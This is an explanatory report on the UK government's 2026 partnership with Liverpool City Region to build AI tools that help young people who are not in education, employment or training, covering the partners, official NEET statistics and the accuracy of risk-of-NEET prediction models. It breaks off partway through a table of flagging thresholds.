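# The UK government's partnership with Liverpool City Region to build AI job-guidance tools for young people

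## The agreement, the partners and the plan for 2027

On 20 November 2026 the UK government and Liverpool City Region agreed a 12-month partnership to build artificial intelligence (AI) tools that help people aged 16 to 24 into jobs, apprenticeships and training. The region is in north-west England and has about 1.6 million people. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made the agreement with Steve Rotheram, the region's elected mayor. From January 2027, engineers from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a central government team that builds AI tools for public services, will work day to day inside the region's Combined Authority and its six councils. No tool exists yet, so there are no results to judge.

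Nearly everything public about the deal comes from the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), a press release issued jointly with the Department for Work and Pensions. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding, i.AI's first with any region. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties intend to do, without binding them as a contract would. Searches in early December 2026 did not find the memorandum's text, a separate statement on the deal from the Combined Authority, or any independent reaction.

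The engineers will start with young people who are NEET ("not in education, employment or training") and those at risk of becoming NEET. The term covers people who are looking for work and people who are not, for instance because of illness or caring duties, but it excludes students without jobs. Nationally, about a million people aged 16 to 24 are NEET. The two target groups pose different problems for software. People who are NEET need a way back into education, work or training, and the first difficulty may be that no service is in touch with them. Those at risk are still in education, an apprenticeship or a job, so identifying them requires predicting who might become NEET.

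### The partners

i.AI is a young unit and a small one. The government launched it in November 2023 with 30 employees. By September 2024 it had more than 40, a little over 60% of its intended size, as Trendall reported in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (2024). In early July 2026 the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* page put the team at about 60, most of them recruits from outside the civil service. Only some of the 60 are engineers. The rest work on design, product management, delivery, operations and strategy.

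The unit began in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. In July 2024 a new government moved it and two other digital teams to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Mark Say described in *Government digital functions move to DSIT*. In January 2025 it merged with those teams and the Geospatial Commission to form a new Government Digital Service, according to the government's page on the *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*.

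In July 2026, the government broke up the science department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department, and responsibility for public sector AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office. i.AI could have gone to either department, and the fact sheet does not name it. It is most likely back in the Cabinet Office, because the Cabinet Office led the Liverpool announcement four months later.

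The same reorganisation created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is backing the Liverpool partnership. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and get public services using AI. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, which had unusual freedom to act and direct access to the Prime Minister. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce and reports to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Narayan leads it and attends Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a senior official, became its director general in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Taskforce's backing should help when i.AI needs another department to release data or staff time. It is weaker as an endorsement, because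 Narayan also made the deal.

The main partner on the Liverpool side is the Combined Authority, through which six neighbouring councils (Halton, Knowsley, Liverpool, Sefton, St Helens and Wirral) act together under an elected mayor. Combined authorities deal with matters that cross council boundaries, such as transport, adult skills and economic development, while the councils keep their own children's services and education responsibilities. This probably explains why the engineers will work in the councils as well as at the Combined Authority. Councils hold much of the information about a particular 16-year-old, and each is likely to have its own systems and ways of recording it.

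The region has its own AI body with a confusingly similar name, the Liverpool City Region AI Task Force. Rotheram announced its 15 members on 16 September 2026. Nicola Hodson, former chief executive and chair of IBM in the UK and Ireland, chairs it, and the members include people from Alder Hey, an NHS trust, and the Hartree Centre, a public computing research centre. Its role is advisory, as Eichler reported in *Mayor unveils AI task force to drive 'AI for Good' ambitions* (2026), and it works alongside Tiffany St James, the Combined Authority's Chief AI Officer. St James was appointed after a national recruitment process. The Combined Authority describes her as the government's first Head of Public Participation and a co-founder of a digital consultancy.

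The region's Task Force may be able to do little for this project. Its first meeting was not due until after an AI summit in October, according to *Metro Mayor unveils region’s ‘exceptional’ AI task force* (Hodgson, 2026). Members serve for two years and meet quarterly, according to techUK's call for applicants, *Wanted AI leaders and innovators*, so the group will meet about four times during a 12-month project. It can question the plan and suggest changes, but it cannot supervise engineers who may be altering a tool every week.

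### Tools for advisers and tools for jobseekers

The partners have announced tools for two sets of users, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some of the tools are for advisers, the trained people who help a young person find work, training or education. Information that might worry an adviser can currently be spread across several public services. The partners want to see whether combining it would show advisers sooner who needs help. Rotheram said that together the partners can "identify young people who need support".

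The Cabinet Office described the data for this only as information that government and councils already hold. That probably includes school attendance, exam results, council records of what teenagers do after leaving school, and benefit claims, but this is a guess based on the records public bodies keep.

It is also unclear what the software would do with the information. The modest version is a single screen showing an adviser records that previously sat in four or five systems. It makes no predictions and leaves the interpretation to the adviser, but it can still mislead if the records are out of date or belong to the wrong person. The ambitious version is a risk score, which estimates how likely a young person is to become NEET. The software then does some of the interpreting, and it will flag some people who would have been fine and miss others who will become NEET. The partners could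 truthfully describe either version as AI that helps advisers spot who needs support. This is the most important design choice, and nobody has announced which version the partners will build.

The other tools are for young jobseekers themselves. These have been publicly described in even less detail, as clearer and more joined-up support, with AI helping a person find the right path. That might mean a recommender system, which is software that ranks jobs, occupations or courses for a particular person, or a chatbot that answers questions about apprenticeships and helps with applications. A tool of this kind can run on what the user chooses to type in, without six councils and several government departments first having to agree on sharing records. If anything reaches the public early in 2027, it will therefore probably be this kind of tool.

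Each kind of tool also needs its own test, because a good result for one would be almost no evidence about the other. The test for an advisers' tool is whether it identifies the right people and whether the adviser then has anything useful to offer them. The test for a jobseekers' tool is whether it leads people to work or training they would not have found anyway.

### What the partners have promised

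The public account of the deal includes both promises and hopes. The partners will only "explore" several of the most interesting ideas, including joining records.

| Subject | Firm commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A 12-month partnership, with work from January 2027 | Whether the 12 months run from the signing or from January |
| People | A first focus on 16 to 24-year-olds who are NEET or at risk of it | Which of them come first, and in which council areas |
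| Personal information | Data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments before anyone uses it | Whether to join records across services, and which ones |
| Decisions | Trained professionals always decide on a young person's support | How far the software shapes whom those professionals see |
| Ownership | Public ownership of the tools | Which public body owns them, and who pays to run them afterwards |
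| Other regions | None | An ambition to work with other mayoral authorities in England |
| Other services | None | Possible uses elsewhere in public services, including healthcare |

The partners have also said the work will follow the region's Community Charter on Data and AI, a set of principles that residents wrote.

Under these terms, the partners could spend the year building a jobseekers' tool, decide against joining any records, and still keep every firm promise. The team has good reason not to promise how it will use data it has not yet looked at, and i.AI and the local partners were still agreeing their priorities when ministers announced the deal. But it is too early to describe the project as a system for predicting which teenagers will drop out, or to say that it will find them in time.

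The promise about decisions is worth having, but it only protects young people who reach an adviser, because a human will then choose what help to offer them. If an adviser has 200 names, time for 40, and works down a list ordered by the software, the software's ranking in effect determines which 160 people the adviser doesn't get to. The promise doesn't rule this out. Whether it happens in Liverpool will depend on how busy the advisers are and how the tool presents its results.

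The government wants to take what works to the other mayoral strategic authorities, the official term for regional bodies like the Combined Authority. Public ownership should make this easier, because those regions would not need to buy a licence. Upkeep is harder. Someone has to fix a tool when a council changes its database or a college renames its courses, and the partners have not said who will do that after the 12 months are over. If the 12 months run from the signing, they end in November 2027, after little more than ten months of work.

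Searches also found no budget, number of engineers or measure of success. Andrew Western, the employment minister, mentioned a £2.5 billion investment when he welcomed the deal, but that is the government's national spending on youth employment. i.AI's size puts some limit on the number of engineers. Ten would be a sixth of the unit, but fewer than two for each of the seven organisations they will be working in. A team of that size can build one or two tools properly, but could not rebuild the information systems of six councils.

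The missing measure of success is the more serious gap, because other regions are supposed to learn from Liverpool. The number of young people who are NEET rises and falls with the economy, and other local schemes could also affect it. The region is one of the government's "trailblazers", areas testing new ways to support people who are out of work or NEET under a £240 million national programme, The Guide Liverpool reported. The Liverpool City Region Combined Authority has separately announced £8.5 million for work experience for young people furthest from the labour market. If fewer people are NEET at the end of 2027, any of these schemes could have contributed. To tell how much the AI tools helped, the partners would need to decide before the tools go live what they will count and whom they will compare.

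### From the Milburn review to a White Paper

The agreement was part of the government's first response to an independent review of young people and work that ministers had commissioned. Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, published the review's final report on 17 November 2026 and called for earlier and better coordinated help. The government replied the same day, and Narayan and Rotheram made their agreement three days later.

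Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, replied in the House of Commons that the government supports Milburn's first key recommendation, an Opportunity and Support Guarantee backed by legislation. The guarantee would give every young person who is neither earning nor learning a credible route into education, training, an apprenticeship, high-quality work experience or a job. The government also accepts his second, a more personal, locally run service that combines employment, education, skills and health support. McFadden (2026) said in *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* that, in the new system, a young person who falls out of education or work should have one place to go, one trusted person responsible for helping them, and one plan.

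The Department for Work and Pensions' *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026) sets out plans for new locally led youth services from 2027, which mayors and local leaders will shape to fit their areas. It also schedules a White Paper (a formal statement of the government's plans) for that year, with legislation to follow. Until then, young people keep the benefits and support they are eligible for now.

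Ministers understandably wanted an AI project alongside this. One trusted person with one plan needs the information that the school, the council and the job centre already hold, and the advisers' tools are an attempt to provide it. But the timing is awkward, because i.AI's engineers will spend 2027 fitting tools to the way advisers work while the government is changing how that work is organised, and perhaps who employs the advisers. A tool that depends closely on one council's current procedures could be out of date within months. This is less of a risk for the jobseekers' tools, since a 19-year-old looking for an apprenticeship has much the same questions whoever runs the service.

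The reforms could also change what happens to a young person whom the software flags. At the moment the partners are talking about offers of help. McFadden told the Commons that opportunity must come with responsibility, and that the state should expect young people who can take part to take up the support available. Milburn has proposed a youth allowance for people to live on while they receive that support. If ministers make the allowance conditional on taking part, a flag on an adviser's screen could become the first step towards an obligation, and a mistaken flag would have worse consequences for a young person than an unnecessary phone call. Their plans should be clearer once the White Paper is published, but the legislation will come later, and the 12 months in Liverpool may well be over by then.

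## Official statistics on young people out of work and education

In July to September 2026, 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 in the UK were not in education, employment or training (NEET), or 12.7% of the age group. According to the House of Commons Library, 38% of them were unemployed, meaning they were looking for work and could start within two weeks. The other 62% were economically inactive, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work. A tool that finds vacancies is immediately useful only to the unemployed group.

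Many inactive young people do want to work, study or train. In a survey for the Milburn review, 84% of 417 NEET young people said they wanted a job, education or training (Milburn, 2026, *Young people and work*, interim report). People who answer surveys may be keener than people who don't, but the gap between 84% and 38% is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

The NEET rate was 9.7% in early 2021. It rose to 13.2% by the end of 2024 and 13.5% in January to March 2026, when the number of young people who were NEET passed a million for the first time since 2013. It has fallen in both quarters since then. Measuring from early 2021 exaggerates the rise somewhat, because the furlough scheme was holding down unemployment at the time, and the rate had not dropped below 10% at any other point in 25 years.

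Inactive young people account for two-thirds of the rise since 2021 in the number not in education, employment or training (NEET), according to *NEET analysis* (2026) by the think tank IPPR. They have benefited little from the recent improvement. EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026) reports that 596,000 young people were inactive, close to a record, and that Ben Harrison of the Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, credited the latest quarterly fall in NEET numbers to lower youth unemployment.

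### How the survey counts people

The figures on young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) come from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics interviews a sample of households. There is no register of NEET people, so statisticians sort respondents into categories by their answers about work, study and job hunting, then scale the results up to the whole population.

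A survey sample that is large enough for the whole workforce contains far fewer NEET young people. The Office for National Statistics acknowledged in *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026) that the estimates are still volatile, particularly for mid-2023 and 2024, though it has improved its methods since January 2024. The latest quarterly fall of 22,000 is about three in every thousand people in the age group, a very small change to detect with a household survey. Another reason for caution is that the rate for young men was 2.9 percentage points above the rate for young women in 2024 but below it in the latest quarter, though some of that change may be real.

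The longer trend is better supported, because the Resolution Foundation's *Disability and ill-health set to push the number of young people* found the same rise in administrative data, the records that public bodies keep in the course of their work.

The survey is of little use for Liverpool City Region because the Office for National Statistics doesn't publish NEET estimates for any area smaller than the UK. The region has about 2.3% of the UK's population, so two or three of every hundred NEET young people in the national sample would live there, spread across six councils. At the national rate, the region would have about 22,000 NEET young people, assuming it has a typical share of people this age. The true figure is probably higher, because eight of the ten English councils where young people are most likely to be NEET are in the North and the Midlands. This estimate would be a poor baseline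 for judging a project because it is calculated from the national rate, not measured locally.

Councils track 16 and 17-year-olds, and the Department for Education publishes the results by council. The results cover young people whom the council knows to be NEET and those whose activity is "not known" because the council could not establish what they were doing. The combined share ranges from 1% in Barnet to 21.5% in Dudley. Milburn attributed some of that range to differences in how councils track and support young people. He must be right, because differences between local economies could not plausibly explain all of it.

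This can mislead anyone measuring the effect of the Liverpool tools. An imaginary council has 5,000 residents aged 16 and 17, of whom 200 are NEET and 300 are "not known". If a new tool helps staff trace all 300, and 60 of them turn out to be NEET, the council's NEET count rises from 200 to 260 while its combined figure falls from 500 to 260. The NEET count appears to have worsened and the combined figure to have improved, although no young person's situation has changed. The partners should therefore report the NEET and "not known" figures separately, and record both for each of the six councils before the work begins.

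### Which public bodies can see which young people

Most NEET people are too old to be counted in the council figures. According to *NEET Trends Analysis (Q1 2026)* (2026), by the youth employment research charity Youth Futures Foundation, 7% are 16 or 17, 60% are 18 to 22, and 33% are 23 or 24. At those shares, the rough estimate above would include about 1,500 people aged 16 or 17 in Liverpool City Region and more than 20,000 who are older.

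The legal duty to stay in education or training ends at 18, and councils largely stop tracking young people. After that, other services see only those who come to them. The share of young people in England who are not in education, employment or training (NEET) nearly trebles at 18, to 13%, and reaches 20% among 21-year-olds.

| Body | Young people it can see | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and colleges | Their current students | Anyone who has left |
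| Councils | 16 and 17-year-olds, and some older people they support, such as care leavers | Most people aged 18 and over |
| Department for Work and Pensions | People who claim benefits | The 44% or so of NEET young people who claim no out-of-work benefit |
| NHS | Its patients | Anyone not in treatment; staff do not routinely ask patients whether they are working or studying |

The young people missing from these figures are usually called the "hidden NEET". In 2023/24, England had around 314,000 people aged 18 to 24 who were not in work, not in education and not receiving benefits. If they were spread evenly across England, about 8,500 would live in Liverpool City Region. The national estimate combines survey answers with government databases and education records. It gives a total, but not the names and phone numbers advisers would need to contact these people.

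Finding these people is the most natural use for a tool that joins records, but not all of them need to be found. Nearly 40% are looking for work or a suitable course, and many others are waiting to start a job or course or are on a gap year. A 19-year-old with a university place for September counts as NEET all summer, as does someone who has barely left the house since school, and the two look identical in benefits records. Joined records could distinguish them only if one of them showed the university place.

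About 300,000 people aged 16 to 24 care for a relative or friend, up from 200,000 a decade earlier, and in many cases no institution knows about it. Software cannot join up information that no one has recorded, so an adviser would have to ask young people about circumstances like this.

### Milburn's diagnosis

Milburn described a system that loses touch with young people and then pays for the consequences. Some of his figures are stronger than others.

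The best-known statistic is that 61.6% of NEET young people are recorded as never having had a job, compared with 42% twenty years ago. The survey question leaves out casual and holiday work, and Youth Futures Foundation advises against concluding that these people have never worked. Someone who worked two summers in a café in Southport could count as never having had a job. The rise is still worrying because employers may also give little weight to casual and holiday work.

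The health figures matter more for designing any tool. In 2025, 44% of NEET young people reported a health condition that limited the work they could do, up from 26% in 2015. The number who are inactive because of long-term sickness doubled between 2021 and 2026, to 249,000. Neurodevelopmental conditions such as autism are now the most common main condition in that group, at 95,000 people, followed by mental health conditions at 74,000. A list of vacancies is rarely what these people are missing, although a well-informed adviser might be part of it.

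The government spends £8.1 billion a year on the main benefits for people aged 16 to 24, and less than half of that comes with any support or requirement to take part in work or training. The Department for Work and Pensions spends around £25 on benefits for every £1 it spends on employment support for young people, as City AM reported in *Milburn review*. Benefits pay for food and rent, including for people who cannot work, so the ratio doesn't measure waste. It also doesn't show that an extra pound of support would get anyone a job. A more useful figure is the share of NEET young people in England who get meaningful employment support from the welfare system, which is only about one in five.

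Milburn also put the annual cost of the problem at £125 billion. That is about £130,000 for each NEET young person, several times what most of them could earn in a year, because the total includes losses later in life. Dunton (2026) reports in *NEETs report flags departments’ failure to ‘join dots’ for young people* that about £78 billion of it is "scarring", the lasting damage to earnings and tax revenue. Estimates of scarring depend on what would have happened to the same people had they not been NEET, which nobody can observe. It would therefore be unwise to justify a tool by multiplying £130,000 by the number of people it helps.

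One forecast is that 1.25 million young people, more than 16% of the age group, could be NEET within five years. The number was 957,000 at the end of 2025 and is 959,000 now. To reach 1.25 million by the middle of 2031, the number would have to grow by about 60,000 a year. It grew by 89,000 in the year to March 2026, but by only 17,000 in the year to September. The forecast looks more pessimistic than it did in May, though two better quarters from a volatile survey are not enough to dismiss it.

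### What schools already know

Milburn's argument most relevant to the Liverpool project is that the education system already has the data to identify young people at risk of becoming NEET but lacks, in the words Dunton quoted, "the architecture, the funding or the accountability" to act. Ministers and inspectors judge schools by exam results, and colleges receive money for enrolling students, whatever happens to them afterwards. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Education is failing to prepare children for adulthood, finds government review* that Milburn wants schools to be accountable for where their pupils end up.

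If he is right, a risk score for pupils still at school would mostly give teachers a more precise version of what they already know. A head of year would already worry about a 15-year-old who misses two days a week, but she needs somewhere to send him and a reason to prioritise this over exam results. The Combined Authority can do little to give her that reason, because mayors don't control schools. They also don't control the benefits system or the boundaries of NHS services.

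The advisers' tools could still be useful despite this argument, for two reasons. Milburn may be too confident about what schools know, since knowing that a group is at higher risk is different from knowing which of its members will become NEET. More importantly, schools tend not to pass on what they know, so an adviser who meets a former pupil at 19 may have no record of the head of year's concerns. Milburn himself complained that services do not share data. That complaint is compatible with his claim about schools if the claim is about pupils and the complaint is about what happens after they leave.

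That suggests the tool should keep schools' knowledge available after students turn 18 and flag college students who stop attending and appear nowhere else. This would fill a gap that all parties agree exists. Predicting trouble among 15-year-olds would duplicate what schools already know. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, has argued that linked data could help locate the hidden group. Its members sell such systems, so it has a commercial interest, but the statistics support it on this point.

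Milburn's final report, the Department for Work and Pensions' *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026), makes this gap more important. The single trusted adviser he recommends would belong to a new Youth Opportunity Service and stay with each young person until they are securely in work or education. His guarantee would cover everyone aged 18 to 24 who is NEET, whether or not they are looking for a place. The aim is to cut the NEET rate to around 5% over ten years. The service would have to identify these young people without waiting for them to claim a benefit, and share information between organisations that mostly don't do so now.

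*Earning or Learning* (2026), published six months earlier by the think tank Policy Connect, lists data as one of four things the government must reshape if its promises are to reach the young people furthest from help. The other three are accountability, benefits and local funding, which i.AI's engineers cannot work on.

### The supply of jobs and training places

The UK has 2.5 unemployed people for every vacancy, up from about one in 2022. If employers filled every current vacancy with an unemployed person, three in five of the unemployed would still be out of work. New vacancies appear all the time, so the real position is less bleak, but there is still a limit to how far better matching can reduce unemployment. When jobs are scarce, a tool that gets one 19-year-old an interview may simply reduce another's chance of getting one.

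Young people have worse chances of finding work than the average jobseeker. Vacancies for entry-level jobs fell by 12.8% in a year, compared with 8.1% for all vacancies, and employment has shrunk faster in retail, leisure and hospitality, where many people get their first job. Their chances also depend on where they live. Milburn observed that a young person with the same risk factors will do worse in Hartlepool than in Harrogate, because the local economy offers fewer opportunities. For Liverpool City Region, national averages don't show how many suitable openings are within an affordable bus ride of Kirkby or Birkenhead.

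Apprenticeships could be a way round the shortage of ordinary jobs, but young people's apprenticeship starts have fallen by more than 40%. According to FE News, only 2% of current apprentices were NEET beforehand, which is discouraging for a project that names apprenticeships as one of its three destinations. The low share could mean that NEET young people don't hear about apprenticeships, which a recommender system might fix. It could equally mean that employers prefer applicants straight from school or already on their staff, and a recommender system would not change that.

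The government plans to create 50,000 more apprenticeships for young people over three years. Emily Andrews of the Learning and Work Institute, a research body, wants ministers to create education and training places faster and to open employment support to people who are not on benefits, as Vigar (2026) reported in *Responding to the latest NEET data, November 2026*. Andrews welcomed a recent decision to fund colleges for every 16 to 18-year-old they teach. Such funding may do more for a 17-year-old looking for a course than any search tool, because a tool cannot help if the courses are full.

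AI may itself be reducing the number of first jobs. Milburn called AI's effect on the labour market a live debate and declined to predict the outcome. The vacancy figures show that openings have fallen but not why, and there are other explanations. The British Chambers of Commerce, for instance, blames the rising cost of employing people.

Between 2021 and early 2026, the NEET rate among people aged 22 to 24 rose by 6.3 percentage points for non-graduates, to 22.5%, but by only 1.8 points for graduates, to 10.4%. This is evidence against AI being the main cause so far, because graduates usually start in the office jobs that current AI does best and so should have been affected most. The figures fit better with a slump in retail and hospitality than with the automation of office work. They aren't conclusive, because graduates who fail to get office jobs may take shop and bar work instead,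 pushing out people with fewer qualifications. The figures also stop in March 2026, and AI has improved considerably since then.

Automation has more clearly changed how young people apply for jobs. Milburn heard from people who had sent dozens or even hundreds of applications and received no reply, and he described employers screening applicants by online test, recorded interview or algorithm before meeting them. A chatbot that helps people write applications could make this worse if everyone uses it, because employers who receive more applications have more reason to automate screening. The Liverpool partners would do better to help people make a few well-chosen applications than many.

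### Which causes better information could address

The case for better information is strongest for young people over 18 who want help but aren't in touch with any service. Their obstacle is a lack of information, and time seems to matter. Among those who have been NEET for less than a year, 65% are back in work or education the following year, compared with 25% of those who have been NEET for longer. Part of this gap must arise because people with fewer problems find something quickly, so those who remain NEET tend to have more problems. Reaching everyone within a year would therefore not raise the 25% to 65%, but it would be surprising if a year of isolation did no harm of its own.

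Information could also help people get what they are already entitled to. Milburn proposes paying employers £3,000 for taking on someone who has been NEET for six months, and offering a guaranteed job after twelve. Both measures depend on knowing how long each person has been NEET. Advisers can track this without prediction if each person's records follow them from college to council to job centre and the adviser receives a reminder in month five.

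For unemployed people who are already looking for work, better information helps only to the extent that they do not know what is available. It might fill a vacancy sooner or help someone avoid a course that would not lead to a job. But it does not create vacancies, and with 2.5 unemployed people for each vacancy, the shortage of jobs is probably the larger part of the problem.

Ill health is even harder to address. An adviser who knows that a young man is waiting for an autism assessment can stop sending him to noisy group interviews, but the assessment, the treatment and an employer willing to make adjustments must come from elsewhere. The NHS also does not routinely share data with schools, colleges or job centres. For the quarter of a million young people who are inactive because of long-term sickness, a tool could improve the advice they get without addressing the main reason they are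 out of work.

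## Tests of how well data predicts who will become NEET

Many councils in England already use a Risk of NEET Indicator (RONI), which draws on school and council data to flag pupils who may become NEET. According to Youth Futures Foundation's *Research into the use and effectiveness of Risk of NEET Indicators* (2026), the aim is to support pupils before they leave compulsory education. If the Liverpool partners build a risk score, they will need to show that it predicts more accurately than a RONI.

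### How a RONI works

Building a RONI involves choosing the risk factors, linking the records that show which pupils have them, adding up each pupil's points, and setting a threshold above which a pupil gets attention.

The Department for Education's *Identify and support young people at risk of being NEET* (2025) lists 21 risk factors, including poor attendance, low exam results, exclusion from school, time in care and homelessness. It adds some that experienced staff watch for, such as having a brother or sister who is NEET. Councils usually use a shorter list. Cornwall Council's *Development of a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) Model*, for example, combines factors including attendance, exclusions, care experience and special educational needs.

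Linking the records takes a lot of work, because a council may keep special needs, care and participation data in separate databases that cannot exchange data. The Department has therefore built a national RONI tool. Twice a year, the tool takes data on pupils in Years 10 and 11 (aged 14 to 16) from the National Pupil Database, the government's main collection of school records, and matches it with each council's tracking data.

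In the simplest RONI, every factor is worth one point. Some councils give extra points to the factors they think matter most. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, Oxfordshire's list gave one point to likely factors and two to factors with strong historical evidence.

The threshold then determines how long the list is. School staff are supposed to review the names, because they may know about a bereavement or a supportive relative that no database records. Under the Department for Education's *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach*, updated in July 2026, software still gives each young person a risk score, and staff combine it with their own judgement.

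Blackpool's tool is the best-documented local example. Addario, Wilson and colleagues (2026) interviewed the people who run and use it for *NEET Risk Index*, a report by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen). The tool gives pupils one point for each of 15 indicators that applies to them, up to a maximum of 14 because two of the indicators cannot both apply to the same pupil. One to three points means low risk, four to six medium and seven or more high. Caseworkers start with the high-risk group. Schools supply the data, sometimes from memory, for 70% to 90% of pupils.

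Nobody knows how accurate Blackpool's tool is. The council could not establish what most of the pupils did after 16, so it could not check whether seven points was a sensible threshold or whether the indicators should be worth equal points.

### The NEET Risk Index

NatCen's own index uses weights estimated from what happened to pupils, instead of equal points. The researchers used records for 1,090,555 people who attended state schools in England and finished Year 11 in 2011 or 2012. They linked these school records to later data on education, employment and benefits, up to age 24. These were the most recent pupils to reach that age before the pandemic.

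The researchers predicted who would spend at least 12 months in a row as NEET at some point between the ages of 16 and 24. About 12% of the sample, or 134,147 people, did. This measure differs from the official NEET rate, which includes people who are between courses for a few weeks. For each month, the researchers looked for the person in education records, then in benefits, employment and council tracking data. Anyone who appeared in none of them counted as NEET. This method picks up the "hidden NEET" who claim no benefits, but may also pick up people who had moved abroad.

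The team fitted a separate model for each school year from Year 6 (age 10 to 11) to Year 11, using only the risk factors that schools had recorded by then. Each is a logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ + c

In this formula, p is the pupil's chance of a 12-month NEET spell, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. Each I is 1 if the pupil has that risk factor and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight of that factor. The constant b is the same for every pupil, and c is an adjustment for the council where the pupil lives. To get the index, NatCen drops b, adds up the other terms and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. For Year 11, the score is (total + 1.54) ÷ 10.25 × 100.

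The Year 11 model has 23 predictors. The last column below shows how much each one multiplies a pupil's odds of becoming NEET, after controlling for the others.

| Risk factor | Share of pupils with it | Share of those who became NEET | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GCSE passes (compared with five good passes including English and maths) | under 1% | 73% | 5.3 |
| Ever in care | 1% | 52% | 2.9 |
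| Free school meals for three years or more | 16% | 29% | 2.2 |
| Missed at least 10% of Year 11 | 7% | 41% | 1.8 |
| Ever lived in one of the most deprived fifth of areas | 26% | 21% | 1.5 |
| Excluded for a fixed term in Year 11 | 5% | 30% | 1.2 |
| First language not English | 12% | 10% | 0.6 |

Excluded pupils were almost three times as likely as others to become NEET, but exclusion itself adds little to the prediction because most of these pupils also had poor results, absences or other problems already included in the model. A RONI that gives every risk factor equal points counts these overlapping problems several times, which is a good reason to weight them. The Department's 2025 guidance also lists English as an additional language as a risk factor, but in NatCen's data these pupils were less likely to become NEET. A council that gave a point for it would rank pupils as higher risk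 because of something associated with lower risk.

The weights given to risk factors can change a pupil's risk rating. Two imaginary Year 11 pupils both have good GCSEs and live in an area with average risk. One has been in care and has missed a fifth of the school year. The other has had a fixed-term exclusion this year and gets school support for a moderate learning difficulty. Blackpool's tool gives each two points and rates both as low risk. On NatCen's weights, the first has about a 15% chance of a long NEET spell and an index score of 31, while the second has about a 6% chance and a score of 21. NatCen sets the boundary between low and medium risk at 30, so the first pupil is rated medium risk and the second low.

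NatCen used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each model ranks pupils. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became NEET had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Year 11 model scored 0.83, the Year 10 model scored a little over 0.80, and the models for earlier years scored lower.

The best model is available too late for much of the work because it needs GCSE results, which come out in August, when Year 11 pupils have already left. An adviser helping someone choose a college course in the spring would have to use something closer to the Year 10 model, which is still good but leaves out the strongest predictor.

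### The six Liverpool City Region councils

NatCen published results for each council, including all six in the region. The data covered 32,462 pupils in those six councils, of whom 5,365 (16.5%) had a 12-month NEET spell, compared with 12% for England.

| Council | Share with a 12-month NEET spell | Odds compared with similar pupils in an average area |
|---|---|---|
| Halton | 15.6% | 11% higher |
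| Knowsley | 17.7% | 2% higher |
| Liverpool | 19.0% | 19% higher |
| Sefton | 13.8% | 22% higher |
| St Helens | 17.5% | 40% higher |
| Wirral | 14.9% | 13% higher |

Knowsley and St Helens have almost the same NEET rate, but for different reasons. Pupils' own records account for nearly all of the rate in Knowsley. In St Helens, pupils did considerably worse than their records predicted, which might reflect the local job market, colleges or bus services. A risk score for individual pupils is therefore likely to miss more of the causes in St Helens.

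Across England, where a pupil lives adds little to the prediction once the model includes the pupil's record. Differences between councils made up 3.4% of the variation in NEET risk before NatCen added any risk factors, and 1.7% in the full Year 11 model. For a pupil with no recorded risk factors, the estimated chance of a long NEET spell ranges from about 2% in Wokingham to just over 5% in County Durham.

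### Counting the mistakes

An adviser will probably care most about the share of a tool's flags that are correct, which AUROC doesn't measure. That share depends on how common the outcome is, as well as on the tool's sensitivity (the share of future NEET people it flags) and specificity (the share of everyone else it doesn't flag).

Suppose that 80 pupils in a year group of 1,000 will become NEET. A tool with 60% sensitivity flags 48 of them and misses 32. If its specificity is 85%, it correctly clears 782 of the other 920 pupils and wrongly flags 138. Only 48 of the 186 flagged pupils, or 26%, are therefore true cases. Pupils who will not become NEET outnumber those who will by more than eleven to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false positives.

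Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The sensitivity and specificity figures in this table are invented, but the trade-off applies generally.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pupils flagged | True cases | Share of flags that are right | NEET pupils missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 95% | 74 | 28 | 38% | 52 |
| Middle | 60% | 85% | 186 | 48 | 26% | 32 |
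| Low | 80% | 65% | 386 | 64 | 17% | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one correctly identifies 16 more young people but wrongly flags another 184. This is worthwhile if a flag leads to a text message about a college open day, but not if it leads to ten hours of a caseworker's time.

NatCen's published figures allow the same exercise with real pupils. The researchers flagged the 52,021 people whose estimated chance of becoming NEET was above 50%, and 64% of them did become NEET. The model flagged only 25% of all those who became NEET (its sensitivity), and correctly left unflagged 98% of those who did not (its specificity). NatCen also reports that 89% of its predictions were correct, which is only slightly better than the 88% that would have been correct if it had predicted that nobody would become NEET.

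Addario and colleagues advise against using the index as a yes-or-no test. They point out that someone with a 30% chance of becoming NEET is well above the 12% average and may deserve attention, even though they will probably avoid it. This is sensible, but an adviser with limited time has to stop somewhere on the list, which in effect sets a threshold.

The number of pupils in each band of the index shows what different stopping points would mean. These figures are per 1,000 pupils.

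| Flag everyone scoring at least | Pupils flagged | True cases | Share of flags that are right | NEET pupils missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 14 | 71% | 92 |
| 50 | 49 | 30 | 60% | 76 |
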